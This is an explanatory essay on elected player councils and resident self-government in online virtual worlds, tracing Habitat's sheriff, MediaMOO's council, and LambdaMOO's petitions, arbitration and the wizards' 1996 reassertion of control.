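# Elected player councils and resident assemblies in online virtual worlds

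## What is a player council, and what can an operator give away?

A player council is a small group of players in an online virtual world who represent the others to whoever runs it. The other players usually elect its members. A resident assembly does similar work, but anyone with an account may propose a rule or vote on one. Since the late 1980s, people in a handful of worlds have formed such bodies and used them to draft rules, judge disputes, screen newcomers and argue with companies about what to build.

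A persistent virtual world is a simulated place that keeps running when any one visitor logs off. If someone builds a house or steals from a neighbour, the result is still there the next day. Some of these worlds are games with combat and trade, while others have no set goal, and people go there to build things and talk. The earliest consisted entirely of text. "Resident" here means anyone who enters through an account, including players of games, and "operator" means whoever controls the servers and the code. Linden Lab, a company, operates Second Life, and CCP Games, now called Fenris Creations (Hilmar, 2026, *A New Era*), operates the space game EVE Online. An operator can also be a university laboratory or a few volunteers.

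*Democracy in Cyberspace* (1994), the MIT Communications Forum's record of a public discussion, includes Amy Bruckman's account of the council she created for MediaMOO, a text world for media researchers that she ran as a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab. MediaMOO had about 1,000 members at the time, and some whose friends' applications had been rejected wanted to know who made those decisions. Bruckman founded the council on her own authority, remarking that all democracies start "either by fiat or revolution". Any member who gathered fifteen votes could take a seat, and six people had done so by May 1994. She expected them to vote, but they chose to work by consensus. At least two councillors had to agree before an application could be rejected, and they were stricter than she had been. They also ended the anonymity of guests, which she said she would not have dared to do. When an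 audience member brought up real democracy, she answered that certain barriers would remain "as long as MIT still owns this box".

### Two kinds of control

The central machine matters because the world is stored there. Chip Morningstar and F. Randall Farmer built Habitat, an animated town for owners of the Commodore 64 home computer, for Lucasfilm in the second half of the 1980s. *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat* (Morningstar and Farmer, 1990) describes an arrangement that later worlds have largely kept. The resident's own computer draws the scene and sends requests to a central machine, the backend, which keeps the one authoritative record of who stands where and who owns what. When someone reaches for a lamp, the home computer sends a message, and the backend changes the record and then notifies everyone in the same place, including the person who asked. Nothing has happened until the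 record changes. Morningstar and Farmer also decided that the backend should never trust a player's computer, since they expected people to tamper with their copies of the program, and people did so where the rule was relaxed.

Anyone who can edit that record stands outside the rules it enforces. Farmer, Habitat's first system operator, held the title of Oracle and wrote in *Habitat Anecdotes* (1988) that one keystroke could create or eliminate bank accounts and entire city blocks. He used this power when thieves began to travel unseen, wait for people to put their belongings down, and teleport them away with a cheap magic wand. He limited the wands, which outraged many residents. Some had been using them to rescue people who were lost.

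The operator's other kind of control is contractual. A resident accepts the terms of service, the operator's standard contract, by installing the software or logging on. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted that operators often use these terms to claim everything in the world, including what residents make. Under the contract in Linden Lab's *Terms of Service Archive/Through 6 May 2013*, a Second Life resident's "land" was space that the company licensed, and the company could change the agreement by sending a notice, though material changes took effect only after thirty days. MCV's *Second Life ripe for revolution* quoted an older version that let Linden Lab end an account "at any time for any reason or no reason". In 2010 the company also disclaimed liability for closing accounts if it chose to shut Second Life down, a clause that Engadget's *The Virtual Whirl* (2010)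 found strange.

This wording is common in the industry. Epic Games' licence for *Fall Guys*, an online party game rather than a persistent world, has nearly the same phrase about reasons. Players of Amazon Games titles agree that they own none of their in-game items, however much effort or money they put in.

One incident in Habitat involved both kinds of control. Two staff members were playing monsters in a dungeon, armed with special guns that killed in a single shot. When one of the monsters unexpectedly died, a resident picked up his gun and ran. The staff member playing that monster, who was used to running an ordinary online service, told the resident to return the gun or lose his account. The resident gave it back, but he and his friends were angry. When the same thing happened again, Morningstar and Farmer could also have threatened to cancel the account, but they stayed in character.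 They threatened the new owner as the monster Death, then paid her 10,000 tokens of Habitat money for the gun in a public exchange. They concluded that an operator should work within the world wherever possible.

People who run worlds disagree about whether the contract is bad. At the MIT forum, Farmer argued for clear terms of service because visitors need to know which rules hold in which place, as they do at Disneyland. Bruckman agreed that such terms are clear, but thought that as these systems became a larger part of people's lives, it would be better if the people in them were in control, rather than the owners of the software.

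Morningstar and Farmer distinguished a virtual world's "infrastructure level", the code that acts as its physics, from its "percipient level", what residents see and do. They urged designers to give residents control at the percipient level and to trust nobody with the infrastructure. An operator who follows that advice can let residents make decisions, hold offices and judge disputes, but keeps the means of carrying out or undoing what they decide.

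### Why operators want a council at all

Operators give up power largely because they are tired of using it. On LambdaMOO, a text world that Pavel Curtis started in 1990, the programmers with full control of the database, known as wizards, settled every quarrel until there were about 1,500 regulars and the wizards grew tired of it. Farmer told the MIT forum that in every such system he had seen, "eventually the power is abdicated". He thought technicians had no special gift for government and were merely the first to face the conflicts.

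Companies also get more feedback than they can read. Gianturco (2012), in *Giving Your Players a Voice*, compared taking feedback from game forums to "drinking from a firehose". He argued that by the time a company can show a design in public, it has already spent the money, whereas council members who sign a confidentiality agreement can see the idea while it is still cheap to drop. He chaired EVE Online's council at the time, so he had a reason to favor councils, but this argument doesn't depend on his position. He added that when a council approves an unpopular change, it takes some of the blame.

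Scandal can also lead an operator to create a council. Boing Boing's *EVE Online tries the World of Democracycraft experiment* (2008) traced EVE's council to insider meddling in the game. In an interview with Massively (2009), a CCP researcher also mentioned "events in 2007", but said another cause was that the players had grown in number and begun to look like a society.

Residents can sometimes keep order without a council. A member of the MIT forum's audience recalled a character on DragonMUD, another text world, who had abused several others. Thirty residents met for hours and proposed branding or jailing him. The wizard in charge did nothing, for fear of spoiling the openness that people liked. About 80 per cent of some 500 players then set their software so that they could not see or hear him. After a month and a half he said he had never realised that he could hurt anyone there, and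 after about four months people began to let him back in. This is one person's recollection, and the method works only against other residents, because players cannot mute the operator.

### The six powers

Two councils elected in the same way may hold very different amounts of power, so this section distinguishes six things that a body of residents might be able to do. The examples below are all set in Harrow, an imaginary island world whose operator wants to double the price of boats.

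1. To be told. The company shows the council the new price a month before it takes effect.
2. To raise a matter. The council puts the fishermen's complaint on the agenda, and the company has to reply.
3. To decide it. The council votes for a price of forty coins, and the company's programmers set it to forty.
4. To block it. The council votes no, and the old price stands although the company still wants the rise.
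5. To judge other residents. The council hears the case of a man who rams boats for fun, and bars him from the harbour for a month.
6. To survive the operator's wish to abolish the body. The company, sick of losing over boats, announces that the council is finished, and finds that it cannot make this happen.

These powers differ more than they seem to. A council may learn a great deal but be unable to share it, as when CCP makes its delegates sign a confidentiality agreement. Being able to raise an issue is also much weaker than being able to decide it. When CCP announced its elected council, The Escapist pointed out that even a unanimous vote would not guarantee any change. If a council can block changes, the operator only has to refrain from making them, but if it can decide on changes, the operator has to write the code. Judging is probably the easiest power to give up, because the penalties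 fall on other residents and the operator is rid of a chore.

The value of a council's other rights depends on whether the operator can abolish it. Suppose Harrow's council has a firm right to block price rises, but the company can dissolve the council by posting a notice. Dissolving it would anger customers, bring bad press and lose a few subscriptions. If the company would gain less from the price rise than it would lose this way, the veto holds. Otherwise, the company dissolves the council and raises the price. So the veto works on questions that the company doesn't care much about and fails on the ones where residents most need it. The same is true of a right to decide, or to judge the operator's friends. The rights to be told and to raise matters suffer less because the operator benefits from them too, though it can still stop inviting people whose questions it dislikes. An operator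 can also abolish a council without announcing it, by putting off the next election or leaving letters unanswered.

Anything that makes abolition harder or more expensive therefore makes the other five powers worth more. Examples would be a contract that the operator could not amend alone, or servers that someone else controlled. MediaMOO's members discussed becoming a non-profit organisation, but found a long list of hurdles. The usual position is closer to the one Curtis described to LambdaMOO's residents in December 1992. According to Stanford's *The History of LambdaMoo*, a student project, he acknowledged that his finger was on the "boot button", which could shut the place down, and told them they had nothing to fear "for the foreseeable future". He was free to break that promise. In the *CSM Whitepaper*, the rules for EVE's council, CCP wrote that voters in a democracy can replace their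 legislators, but that "this model cannot be emulated" in EVE because the game depends on CCP's technical support. No council can outlast the servers it runs on, so its survival can never be fully guaranteed.

### Leaving

Even without a council, residents can put pressure on an operator through exit, which means leaving the world or threatening to. Exit works because the operator loses something when people leave, which for a company is mostly money. It is also one of the few things that can hurt an operator that abolishes a council.

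Habitat residents paid eight cents a minute during the trial, and one announced that he was quitting because he had spent $270 in a month, about 57 hours' worth. Others asked for bulk discounts, but Farmer's team adopted none because it judged that every proposed scheme would lose a significant amount of money. The editor of *The Weekly Rant*, Habitat's newspaper, also quit. He had been putting 20 to 40 hours a week into issues of up to 50 pages, and he left after a new publisher brought the paper out late and wanted it shorter, with less fiction. He had a free account, so Habitat lost no fees when he left, but Farmer wrote that the paper would never be the same.

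Exit is blunt, and its force depends heavily on who leaves. It also hurts the person who leaves. Blakely (2026), in a study of The Elder Scrolls Online, observed that such worlds depend on users' emotional, intellectual and monetary investment, which takes time. Users can take little of this with them. A resident who leaves gives up the house, the reputation and most of the friends, and under the usual terms never owned the house. Where unpaid volunteers run a world that has too many people, a few departures might even be a relief.

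### A sheriff for Populopolis

Habitat's makers left it to residents almost from the start to decide how to keep order. Their directive was to stay out of Habitat politics and set up no government. They had put guns in the world because they thought conflict makes drama. Death was temporary, and the victim went home with empty pockets and his head in his hands, but the killings still upset people. After one resident began shooting strangers at random to make a point, the operators polled everyone on whether murder in Habitat was a crime. The vote split evenly between those who said it was and those who said it was part of the fun.

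Accounts differ on what the poll achieved. Morningstar and Farmer wrote in 1990 that they compromised after it by confining theft and gunplay to the land outside the city limits. In Farmer's 1988 account, written closer to the events, that change came before the poll, in response to theft during the first tests, and the vote led to nothing because he saw no case for banning weapons.

Thefts continued because anyone could take what a resident put down, and eventually someone suggested a sheriff. The operators built a voting system, and three candidates debated in the meeting hall of Populopolis, the main town. The favourite had been behind a scheme that exploited mispriced vending machines and multiplied the money supply by five in one night. Farmer, who was invisible, heckled during the debate, asking why anyone should vote for a man who had got his campaign money in such an unusual way.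 The favourite won by a landslide.

For weeks after the election, the sheriff was a figurehead. He had some moral authority, but the software gave him no power that other residents lacked. The operators would have had to code any real power for him, and they could not decide whether that should be a stronger gun or a wand that sent people to jail, or what to do about courts and laws. They eventually held a referendum asking residents what counted as a crime and what the sheriff should be able to do about it. The answers split into two camps, which Morningstar and Farmer called anarchy and government. The trial ended and the operators shut the system down before they could act on the result. Farmer told the MIT forum in 1994 that he had had to abdicate power to a sheriff, but by his own earlier account the sheriff was elected and never given any special powers.

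Later attempts took several forms:

- open ballots, in which any resident may propose a measure and the rest vote on it, as on LambdaMOO;
- elected advisers, who carry residents' views to the operator, as in EVE Online;
- self-governing land, where residents run a part of the world under their own rules, as in Second Life;
- binding polls, whose results the operator promises in advance to carry out;
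- appointed panels, whose members the operator picks, as CCP did in 2003 with a first council that lapsed after about a year.

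## How did LambdaMOO's petitions, ballots and arbitration work?

From 1993, LambdaMOO's residents could vote to require the people who controlled the code to change it. In Habitat, by contrast, residents elected a sheriff, but the operators never gave him any powers. The fullest account of LambdaMOO's system is Jennifer Mnookin's 1996 article *Virtual(ly) Law*, which Ludlow reprinted with an epilogue in *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias* (2001).

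LambdaMOO is a MUD (multi-user dungeon), a text world that many people share over a network. Curtis's *Mudding* defines a MUD partly by players' ability to extend the world themselves. Curtis built LambdaMOO at Xerox PARC, a research centre in Palo Alto. It opened for testing on 30 October 1990, and he announced it officially on 5 February 1991, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *LambdaMOO*. Visitors arrived in the coat closet of a large house whose main rooms resembled those in Curtis's home, and stepped out into a living room where people were usually talking.

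Like Habitat, LambdaMOO kept its whole world in one central record, a database that reported each action as a written sentence to everyone in the same room. Residents could write small programs, so a newcomer might find a working helicopter or a toy that moved other people around. By 1996 LambdaMOO had about 6,000 registered characters, and new applicants waited about eight weeks for one. In a survey of 583 players in December 1993, the average age was just under 24 and 76 per cent said they were men, though nobody could check the answers.

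### The wizards step back

In the early years the wizards were Curtis and a few others who had been there almost from the start. They settled quarrels, set the rules of conduct, and decided who got more quota, the share of disk space that limited how much a resident could build. Their heaviest punishment was to destroy a character. Nobody had elected them, and only Curtis could appoint another.

Curtis gave this up in the post that mentioned his "boot button". Residents came to know the post as "LambdaMOO Takes a New Direction". Charles Stivale, a resident who wrote another chapter of Ludlow's book, dates it to 9 December 1992. Mnookin puts it in early 1993, but the earlier date fits better with press reports from the time. Curtis wrote that more than 800 people a week were connecting from almost 30 countries, and that the wizards were losing the fight to keep them all content. From then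 on the wizards would act only as technicians. They would keep the system running, improve it and stop anyone else from getting wizard powers, but they would no longer discipline people or arbitrate between them.

After the post, the wizards were willing to carry out what the community wanted, but the community had no way to decide what that was. Only a wizard could expel anyone. Stivale reports that Curtis later thought the change had made unfriendliness on LambdaMOO more annoying.

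### The Mr. Bungle affair

The gap became a serious problem in March 1993, in an incident that Julian Dibbell, a resident, described in *A Rape in Cyberspace* (The Village Voice, 1993). On a Monday night, a character called Mr. Bungle, whose owner was logging in from New York University, began using a program known as a voodoo doll in the living room. It printed sentences that made other people's characters appear to do things their owners had not typed. He used it to publish sexually violent descriptions of several characters in front of everyone present. Someone threw him out of the room, but the program also worked at a distance, and he continued until an experienced resident shut his character in a virtual cage.

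Two days later one of the people he had targeted asked for him to be toaded. On some other MUDs, toading turned a character into a toad, but on LambdaMOO it meant permanent expulsion and deletion of the account. Within a day about 50 residents had supported the request and about a dozen had opposed it. Most of LambdaMOO's more than a thousand residents had said nothing.

On the third evening a resident held an open meeting, which about 30 people attended at its peak. They agreed that the offender had behaved badly but disagreed about what to do. Some argued that he could not fairly be toaded because LambdaMOO had no rule against what he had done, and they wanted rules first, perhaps with courts. Others wanted the wizards to take charge again. A third group preferred software to punishment, since anyone could type "@gag" to stop seeing another character's words, but everyone else in the living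 room would still have read them. The anarchists, who included some of the victims, wanted him gone, but only by consensus.

The meeting had no chair with authority and no agreed way to count opinions. Nobody could say how many of the absent residents would have to agree for a decision to represent the community. Mr. Bungle turned up partway through. He described what he had done as a psychological experiment with no consequences for his real life, then expressed half-sarcastic remorse, which led a few people to wonder whether toading was too harsh. By 9:45 only a handful of people were left, and they had decided nothing.

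A wizard called JoeFeedback had said little at the meeting. He took the offence seriously and didn't want a return to rule by wizards, but a collective decision was never going to come. Shortly before ten he toaded Mr. Bungle on his own authority.

Curtis was away on business during the Bungle affair. When he came back, he spent most of a day reading the record, then announced that he would build a system of petitions and ballots whose results would bind the wizards. He hoped this would be "the last socio-technical decision imposed on LambdaMOO by wizardly fiat". Some of the anarchists pointed out that he had imposed universal suffrage without asking anyone. Mnookin's article treats the ballots as part of the original New Direction announcement, but Stivale and Dibbell both place them after the Bungle affair.

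### From petition to ballot

Mnookin describes the procedure as it stood in early 1996. A proposal went through these steps:

1. A resident wrote a petition. Guests could not, and a character had to be at least thirty days old. The petition had to ask for something that needed a technical change in order to reach a social goal, such as an escape-proof jail or a new way of registering characters. It could also ask for a change to the petition system itself. Each petition got its own mailing list, where anyone could argue about it.
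2. Ten residents signed it. A signature did not have to mean support, only that the question deserved everyone's attention. The software would not accept one until the signer had scrolled through the whole text.
3. The author sent it to the wizards for vetting, their check of whether it could go forward. This step depended on a wizard's judgment.
4. A wizard wrote notes on how the change would work in code, so that voters could see roughly what they would be getting. This took both judgment and labour.
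5. The author collected more signatures, until they came to 5 per cent of the average number of votes cast on all ballots so far. If this took too long, the petition expired.
6. Residents voted for two weeks. They could change their votes as often as they liked, and nobody could see how the count stood until voting closed.
7. The measure passed if at least twice as many people voted for it as against it.
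8. A wizard wrote the code. The residents had no means of doing this themselves.

Wizards vetted petitions against five tests. The subject had to be suitable for a petition, and the text had to be precise enough for a wizard to know what to build. The change had to be technically possible, and it could not threaten the working of the database or be likely to conflict with real-world law. The rules forbade wizards to refuse a petition because they thought it was a bad idea. A wizard who refused one explained why on the petition's public mailing list, and the author could revise and resubmit it as often as they liked.

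Mnookin compared the wizards both to a court that ruled on a law before the vote instead of afterwards and to the agency that then had to carry it out. Because the wizards gave their reasons publicly and petitions could be resubmitted without limit, it was harder to bury a proposal quietly. The vetting tests still left the wizards a lot of discretion. One petition for a bill of rights was under consideration for more than a year and never passed vetting, because the wizards found too many details of its implementation unclear. That may have been a fair reading of an ambitious text, but the wizards could have given the same reason for rejecting a proposal they disliked, and the petitioner had nobody to appeal to.

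Another petition would have let residents settle disputes by playing Scrabble. The wizards refused to vet it because two friends could invent a dispute and agree that the winner should get more quota, bypassing the normal system for allocating disk space. The objection is sensible, but it is hard to see which of the five tests the proposal failed. The closest is probably the one about the working of the database, since disk space was limited. The wizards' objection kept the petition from reaching the voters, whereas in a legislature it would have been an argument for them to weigh.

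Wizards had discretion at the coding stage too, because a short text can't specify everything a program has to do. If a ballot asking for an escape-proof jail passed, for example, someone would still have to decide whether prisoners could receive messages, whether visitors could come in, and what would happen if the jailer stopped logging on. The notes written before the vote covered some of these details, and the wizard decided the rest while writing the program.

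### One ballot in numbers

The Bungle affair led to a petition that tried to define virtual rape and recommended toading for anyone found to have committed it. The petition went to a ballot in the spring of 1994. It distinguished acts from speech. Typing a command that showed one's own character or another's doing something counted as an act. Saying, whispering or writing something generally counted as speech, which the petition mostly left alone.

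To reach the ballot, the petition needed a second round of signatures. Mnookin doesn't say how many, but her figures allow an estimate. The three ballots from before 1996 for which she gives complete tallies, including this one, drew 1,087, 989 and 961 voters, counting people who abstained. If those were typical, 5 per cent of the average comes to 51 signatures, or 40 if abstentions didn't count as votes. A few dozen people could therefore put a question to everyone, provided that a wizard had vetted it.

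The measure failed with 541 votes in favour, 379 against and 167 abstentions. Leaving out abstentions, 59 per cent of voters supported it, but it needed twice as many votes in favour as against. It would have passed with 217 more votes in favour, or if 73 people had changed their votes from no to yes. Abstentions seem to have been left out of the count, because a later ballot passed by 321 to 111 with 272 abstentions. If those abstentions had counted against it, that measure would have had less than half the vote.

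Stivale voted against the anti-rape measure. He wrote that he did not approve of the abuse, but thought the text failed to separate abuse from play clearly enough and could itself be misused. It is impossible to know how many others voted no for the same reason. The two-to-one rule favoured the status quo, since slightly more than a third of the votes could stop any measure.

Turnout was also low. Mnookin estimated that on most ballots only about 20 per cent of the eligible residents who logged on during the two weeks voted. The 541 people in favour were about 9 per cent of the registered characters, though many of those belonged to people who rarely visited. A high bar seems reasonable to me when so few people voted and the result could change the world's code, but it also let a small, determined group block changes that most voters wanted.

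By 1 February 1996 residents had passed 44 ballots. Mnookin gives no total for those proposed, so the success rate is unknown. Several measures dealt with crowding and disk space. Another let experienced residents throw a misbehaving guest off the system for an hour if a second resident agreed, and a third let people ban anyone they disliked from their own rooms and objects. Residents also passed a measure against bribery, which barred petition authors from promising signers special treatment, and one that declared the ballot system legitimate.

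### Arbitration

Residents used the new system to set up arbitration for judging each other. The arbitrators were volunteers who had been on LambdaMOO for at least four months. Their authority extended to every resident, including the wizards, though many residents doubted that it applied to wizards.

Anyone could bring a case against one other person at a time, but only if the arbitrator found that they had suffered an actual injury. The two sides chose an arbitrator from the volunteers for the case, and if they couldn't agree, they got one at random. Each case had a public mailing list, where any resident could comment on the facts, the procedure or the arbitrator. The arbitrator heard both sides, gathered information and posted a decision to the list. The rules allowed trials without the accused but discouraged them.

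An arbitrator could impose almost any penalty within LambdaMOO. He could cut someone's quota, destroy his objects, take away some of his commands or order community service. He could also suspend him temporarily, which residents called newting, or remove him permanently, which they called toading. The decision could affect only the two parties, so an arbitrator could not make a new rule for everyone or set a binding precedent. It also could not require anyone to do anything in real life.

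The losing side had no right of appeal, but the other arbitrators voted on whether to uphold or overturn each decision. Overturning a decision took at least five votes against it and more votes against than for, so a vote of four to three against a decision left it standing. If a decision was overturned, the same arbitrator tried again or a new one took over.

In one case, a character called lucifuge2 kept insulting people and using commands that moved them, without their permission, to unpleasant places such as a cinder pile. Almost everyone agreed that he was obnoxious, but some thought toading was too severe because people could block his commands. The arbitrator first proposed revealing information about where he logged in from. After an argument on the mailing list, the arbitrator instead gave him a new, restricted status for two months. He could still talk, and could bring a case if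 someone harassed him, but could do almost nothing else. A resident had designed this status for the case and named it after the "time out" at their four-year-old's day care.

Arbitrators had a practical reason to listen to public comment, because an unpopular decision was more likely to be overturned on review. Public comment could make a sentence harsher as well as milder. In another case against the same person, the other arbitrators overturned the first decision, and the penalty rose from temporary banishment to permanent expulsion.

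Wizards sometimes used arbitration too. A resident who wanted the object number 93939 created and destroyed hundreds of objects to reach it, using up numbers that everyone shared. A wizard could have stopped him directly but brought a case instead, and the resident temporarily lost some of his programming powers.

The arbitrators still depended on the wizards to carry out most penalties, and only wizards could look up the e-mail address or site behind a character. The wizards said they were bound by any decision that survived review, but residents had no way to make a wizard comply.

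Toading removed a character but could not stop its owner from returning, because anyone with a new Internet account could register again. Mr. Bungle's owner seems to have come back as Dr. Jest within days of Mr. Bungle's expulsion. According to The Village Voice, a petition to toad Dr. Jest quickly gathered 52 signatures but had not reached a ballot by December 1993. Stivale reports that an arbitration case eventually removed him, although he refused to recognise the process.

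Everything in this system rested on the promise that Curtis had made, and in May 1996 the wizards withdrew it.

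## Why did LambdaMOO's wizards take their power back?

By May 1996 LambdaMOO's wizards had worn themselves out trying for more than three years to act only as technicians. Stivale (1997) described the disputes of those years in detail in *help manners*. He took part in some of them and acknowledged having friends and enemies on LambdaMOO. He was also close to the owner of SamIAm, the character at the centre of the bitterest case.

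### Dr_Jest and the 1994 ballot

A difficult arbitration case arose in the winter of 1993–94, when a resident accused Dr_Jest, Mr. Bungle's apparent successor, of making homophobic remarks about her. Dibbell told the MIT Communications Forum that Dr_Jest also had a habit of stuffing people into jars that already held a likeness of the dead Bungle. The case set off a huge public argument. Dr_Jest rejected the process, but the arbitrator expelled him.

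Arbitration could therefore bind someone who rejected it, and it could also work quickly. That same winter, a man sent an obscene message to every LambdaMOO character described as female, including Bruckman's. A mediator heard both sides and suspended his right to write programs for three months. The case took about three days, and Bruckman told the forum it was a positive step.

The ballot on virtual rape, which failed that spring, did more harm to relations between residents. A character called Nancy wrote it. SamIAm opposed it and questioned her honesty in the argument over the text. Stivale, who also opposed it, wrote that Nancy and SamIAm already disliked each other by the end of the vote. Many people had characters on both LambdaMOO and MediaMOO, so quarrels that began in one place continued in the other.

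Residents later agreed on a rule about sexual harassment. The 1995 version of the guide to conduct warned that a single simulated rape of an unwilling participant could lead to permanent expulsion after due process. Mnookin (in Ludlow) listed this rule among the measures that voters had approved. The rule was much shorter than Nancy's proposal and left the hard cases to arbitrators, which may be why it passed.

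### The case against SamIAm

By early June 1994 a character called Gru had a case open against SamIAm. According to Stivale, Gru was standing in for several people who did not want to give their names. Accusers' names and complaints were normally public, but the arbitrator, AcidHorse, decided that this matter was so sensitive that both should stay secret. Residents who followed the case could read only what some of the accusers chose to post. Those accusers alleged that SamIAm had verbally abused one or more people and threatened their personal or professional lives outside LambdaMOO.

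Before the arbitrator, AcidHorse, had decided anything, one of the accusers wrote to the administrator of the computer system that SamIAm's owner used at work and reported the alleged offences. SamIAm later identified the writer as Nancy. His owner, a researcher, needed the Internet for a joint project, so he agreed to stop visiting MOOs altogether to keep his access. AcidHorse then suspended SamIAm for six months in his absence.

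Nancy's letter affected real life, where arbitrators had no authority. It had a larger effect than the sentence and took effect sooner. The other arbitrators could have overturned the decision on review, but the suspension ran in full, until about January 1995.

Stivale argued that if SamIAm's accusers had the ample evidence they claimed, they could have used the ordinary procedure. He did not claim that SamIAm was innocent, since he had never seen the charges either. Seth Rich, a LambdaMOO wizard, told Katherine Bunt, a student who interviewed him in 1996, that there had been no stand-in or secret procedure and that Gru had brought the case on his own. Stivale replied that the documents in the case, unlike those in earlier cases, contained no statement of specific charges from the arbitrator.

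Rich's denial appears in Stivale's article only as an opponent's short summary, so the original may have been stronger. Still, only an injured person could bring a case, and if Gru acted alone, it is unclear what his injury was. Stivale overstated when he wrote that SamIAm could not mount a defence. His own notes list SamIAm among those who posted to the case's mailing list, first directly and later through e-mails that other residents forwarded. SamIAm could argue his side, but apparently without an official statement of the accusations against him.

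### Sunny and Tchinek

Sunny, one of the residents who questioned the SamIAm case, spent 1994 trying to show that the people who held positions on LambdaMOO and similar sites were protecting one another's interests. This made her unpopular, and other residents brought several arbitration cases against her. One ballot would have expelled her permanently, but it failed. Stivale doesn't give the vote count. The ballot system allowed voters to punish a named person without a hearing, and Sunny's main protection was probably the two-to-one rule that had defeated Nancy's proposal.

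In late 1995 Sunny had been away so long that LambdaMOO was about to delete her character, as it did with all inactive characters to free disk space. This time residents proposed a ballot called "Save our Sunny", which would have permanently exempted her from deletion. She came back just in time to thank them, so nobody needed to vote.

The arbitration system itself came under attack in January 1995, when a character called Tchinek arrived. Tchinek claimed to represent a group of people, but Stivale's chronology describes the episode as SamIAm's return under a new name. The attack went as follows:

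1. Tchinek posted a copy of the letter to SamIAm's system administrator, with the sender's name, address and institution on it. He replaced it several hours later with a version that left these out.
2. The sender opened two cases, one against Tchinek and one against SamIAm.
3. Tchinek opened a case against every arbitrator on LambdaMOO, and quickly withdrew them all.
4. The arbitration software looked for someone to judge the sender's cases. It excluded any arbitrator who had previously been in a dispute with one of the parties, and Tchinek had now been in a dispute with all of them.

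The exclusion was a sensible rule against biased judges, but it also let anyone disqualify a judge by accusing him. The wizards changed the software at once, and two arbitrators took the cases. Each ruled independently that LambdaMOO should fix the system and leave Tchinek unpunished. One said he was unlikely to take another case, because arbitration was becoming "the haven for the lynch mob". Someone then harassed that arbitrator, and other residents started new cases and petitions against Tchinek.

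In April 1995 residents voted that every character was subject to whatever system of justice the voters had approved, and that arbitrators should ignore claims of exemption. The new rules also stopped people from using several characters to get round a penalty. If an arbitrator suspended one character, the wizards would suspend the owner's others, and the owner could not come back as a guest.

Stivale thought Tchinek had proved that determined people could manipulate arbitration. That seems right, but Nancy's letter had proved it too. The April rules dealt with the Tchinek trick, which had made the system look bad, but did nothing about the complaints to employers and secret charges that had provoked it.

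Residents also sought more general protections during 1995 by proposing a bill of rights, a constitution and a new system of justice, but Stivale reports that every such ballot failed. He blamed a lack of interest among most residents and deadlock among the few who cared over how to reconcile free expression with community standards. Vetting was another obstacle, and had already stopped one petition for a bill of rights.

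### "LambdaMOO Takes Another Direction"

By then, residents regularly complained about the wizards. In a talk printed in MIT's *Virtue and Virtuality* (1996), the proceedings of an April conference, Bruckman described picking a message at random from the last thousand on LambdaMOO's mailing list for social issues. Its writer accused some wizards of stealing another resident's program. He gave them about twenty-four hours to return it and apologise, or he would file disputes against them for breaking the New Direction. Bruckman called the message "totally representative" of the list. She was a critic of LambdaMOO's politics and this was one message, but it shows how residents could use the wizards' own promise against them.

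Less than four weeks later, on 16 May 1996, Curtis posted a statement from all the wizards titled "LambdaMOO Takes Another Direction", which Stivale reprinted in full. The wizards wrote that the line between technical and social decisions was unclear and always would be. They admitted that they had made social decisions since 1992, said that they could not have avoided it, and claimed the right to continue. They were also no longer willing to bear "the harassment that ensues each time we fail to achieve the impossible".

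Technical changes on LambdaMOO could also decide social questions. The wizards' change to the software during the Tchinek affair looked like a repair, but it also decided that he would face trial. Mnookin (in Ludlow) recounted a similar argument between two residents. Yib had written the program that listed places where LambdaMOO's aircraft could land. She refused to list a Swiss cheese helipad on the second floor of Margeaux's house because it did not look enough like an outdoor place. Margeaux argued that the list had become a public transport system and no longer belonged to Yib alone. They settled when Yib published her standards and changed the code so that people could land on their own helipads even if she had not listed them. Wizards faced the same kind of choice when they edited the central database, but their decisions affected everyone on LambdaMOO.

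Residents kept their petitions, ballots and arbitration, but the wizards could now override each of them.

| | From 1993 to May 1996 | After the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting a petition | Wizards applied five published tests and could not refuse a petition because they disliked it | Wizards still used the tests in most cases, but could refuse for other reasons or rewrite the tests |
| A ballot that passed | Wizards promised to carry it out | Wizards could reinterpret or veto any clause if unforeseen difficulties arose |
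| An arbitrator's decision | Other arbitrators could overturn it | Wizards could veto it too |
| Changes to arbitration | The arbitration ballot allowed minor changes | Wizards could veto any change that was clearly not minor or that hindered their work |
| Wizards' own social decisions | Wizards promised to make none | Wizards could make them and no longer had to justify each one |

Residents could still propose measures, but a measure could now pass and take effect only if the wizards allowed it.

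The wizards said some of these changes might be temporary. They thought arbitration worked badly but was too entrenched for the petition system to replace, and they invited residents to design new institutions. They ruled out in advance any election of wizards whom Curtis did not trust and any machine that ran privileged code without human intervention. Their reason was that LambdaMOO ran on one real computer at one real site, where real laws applied and somebody would be responsible for what the computer did.

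### The offer to shut LambdaMOO down

The statement also gave any eligible voter the new power to start a petition to shut LambdaMOO down. The wizards had fixed the petition's wording and approved it in advance, so it skipped the usual vetting. Only one such petition could be active at a time. If it gathered the normal number of signatures, it would go to a vote. If there were at least as many yes votes as no votes, the wizards would close LambdaMOO after eight weeks.

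A shutdown petition needed a much smaller share of the vote than any other measure. If a thousand people voted, an ordinary ballot needed 667 in favour, but 500 were enough to shut LambdaMOO down. Nancy's ballot failed although most voters supported it, and a shutdown petition with the same result would have passed easily. By 1996 a few dozen signatures were probably enough to bring a petition to a vote, although Bruckman had told the MIT Communications Forum in 1994 that the number was 177.

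The wizards explained that some people might hate the new arrangement enough to try to end it through civil disobedience or by making the wizards' lives miserable, so they wanted to offer a vote on shutting LambdaMOO down instead. Curtis now promised to press his "boot button" if residents asked. This was a real concession, because operators rarely let users decide whether a virtual world should exist.

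The option to vote for closing LambdaMOO gave residents very little bargaining power. They could not vote to restore the 1992 promise or replace the wizards, so those who wanted the old system back could vote only to destroy the house, the objects and the community that made it worth having. The wizards also risked little by offering the vote. Unlike a company, they had no subscriptions to lose, and closing would have relieved them of work they had just described as intolerable.

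50 Years of Text Games reports that LambdaMOO was still running in May 2021. Neither that account nor Stivale's, which appeared about a year after the offer, mentions a ballot on closure. About a dozen active players were connected at a typical moment in 2021, and the most recent official news bulletin dated from 2004. Inactive characters could still be deleted, but after a far longer period than the six weeks that had sometimes applied when LambdaMOO was crowded. Most of the people had left, and the shortage of space that had caused many of the early arguments had largely ended.

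### MediaMOO's council

MediaMOO had given up on self-government almost two years earlier, and SamIAm's case played a part in that too. Bruckman had chosen elected councillors because she thought direct democracy on LambdaMOO had failed. According to Stivale, a public online meeting in October 1993 led to the council, which could only advise her. Bruckman dated the start of the experiment to November.

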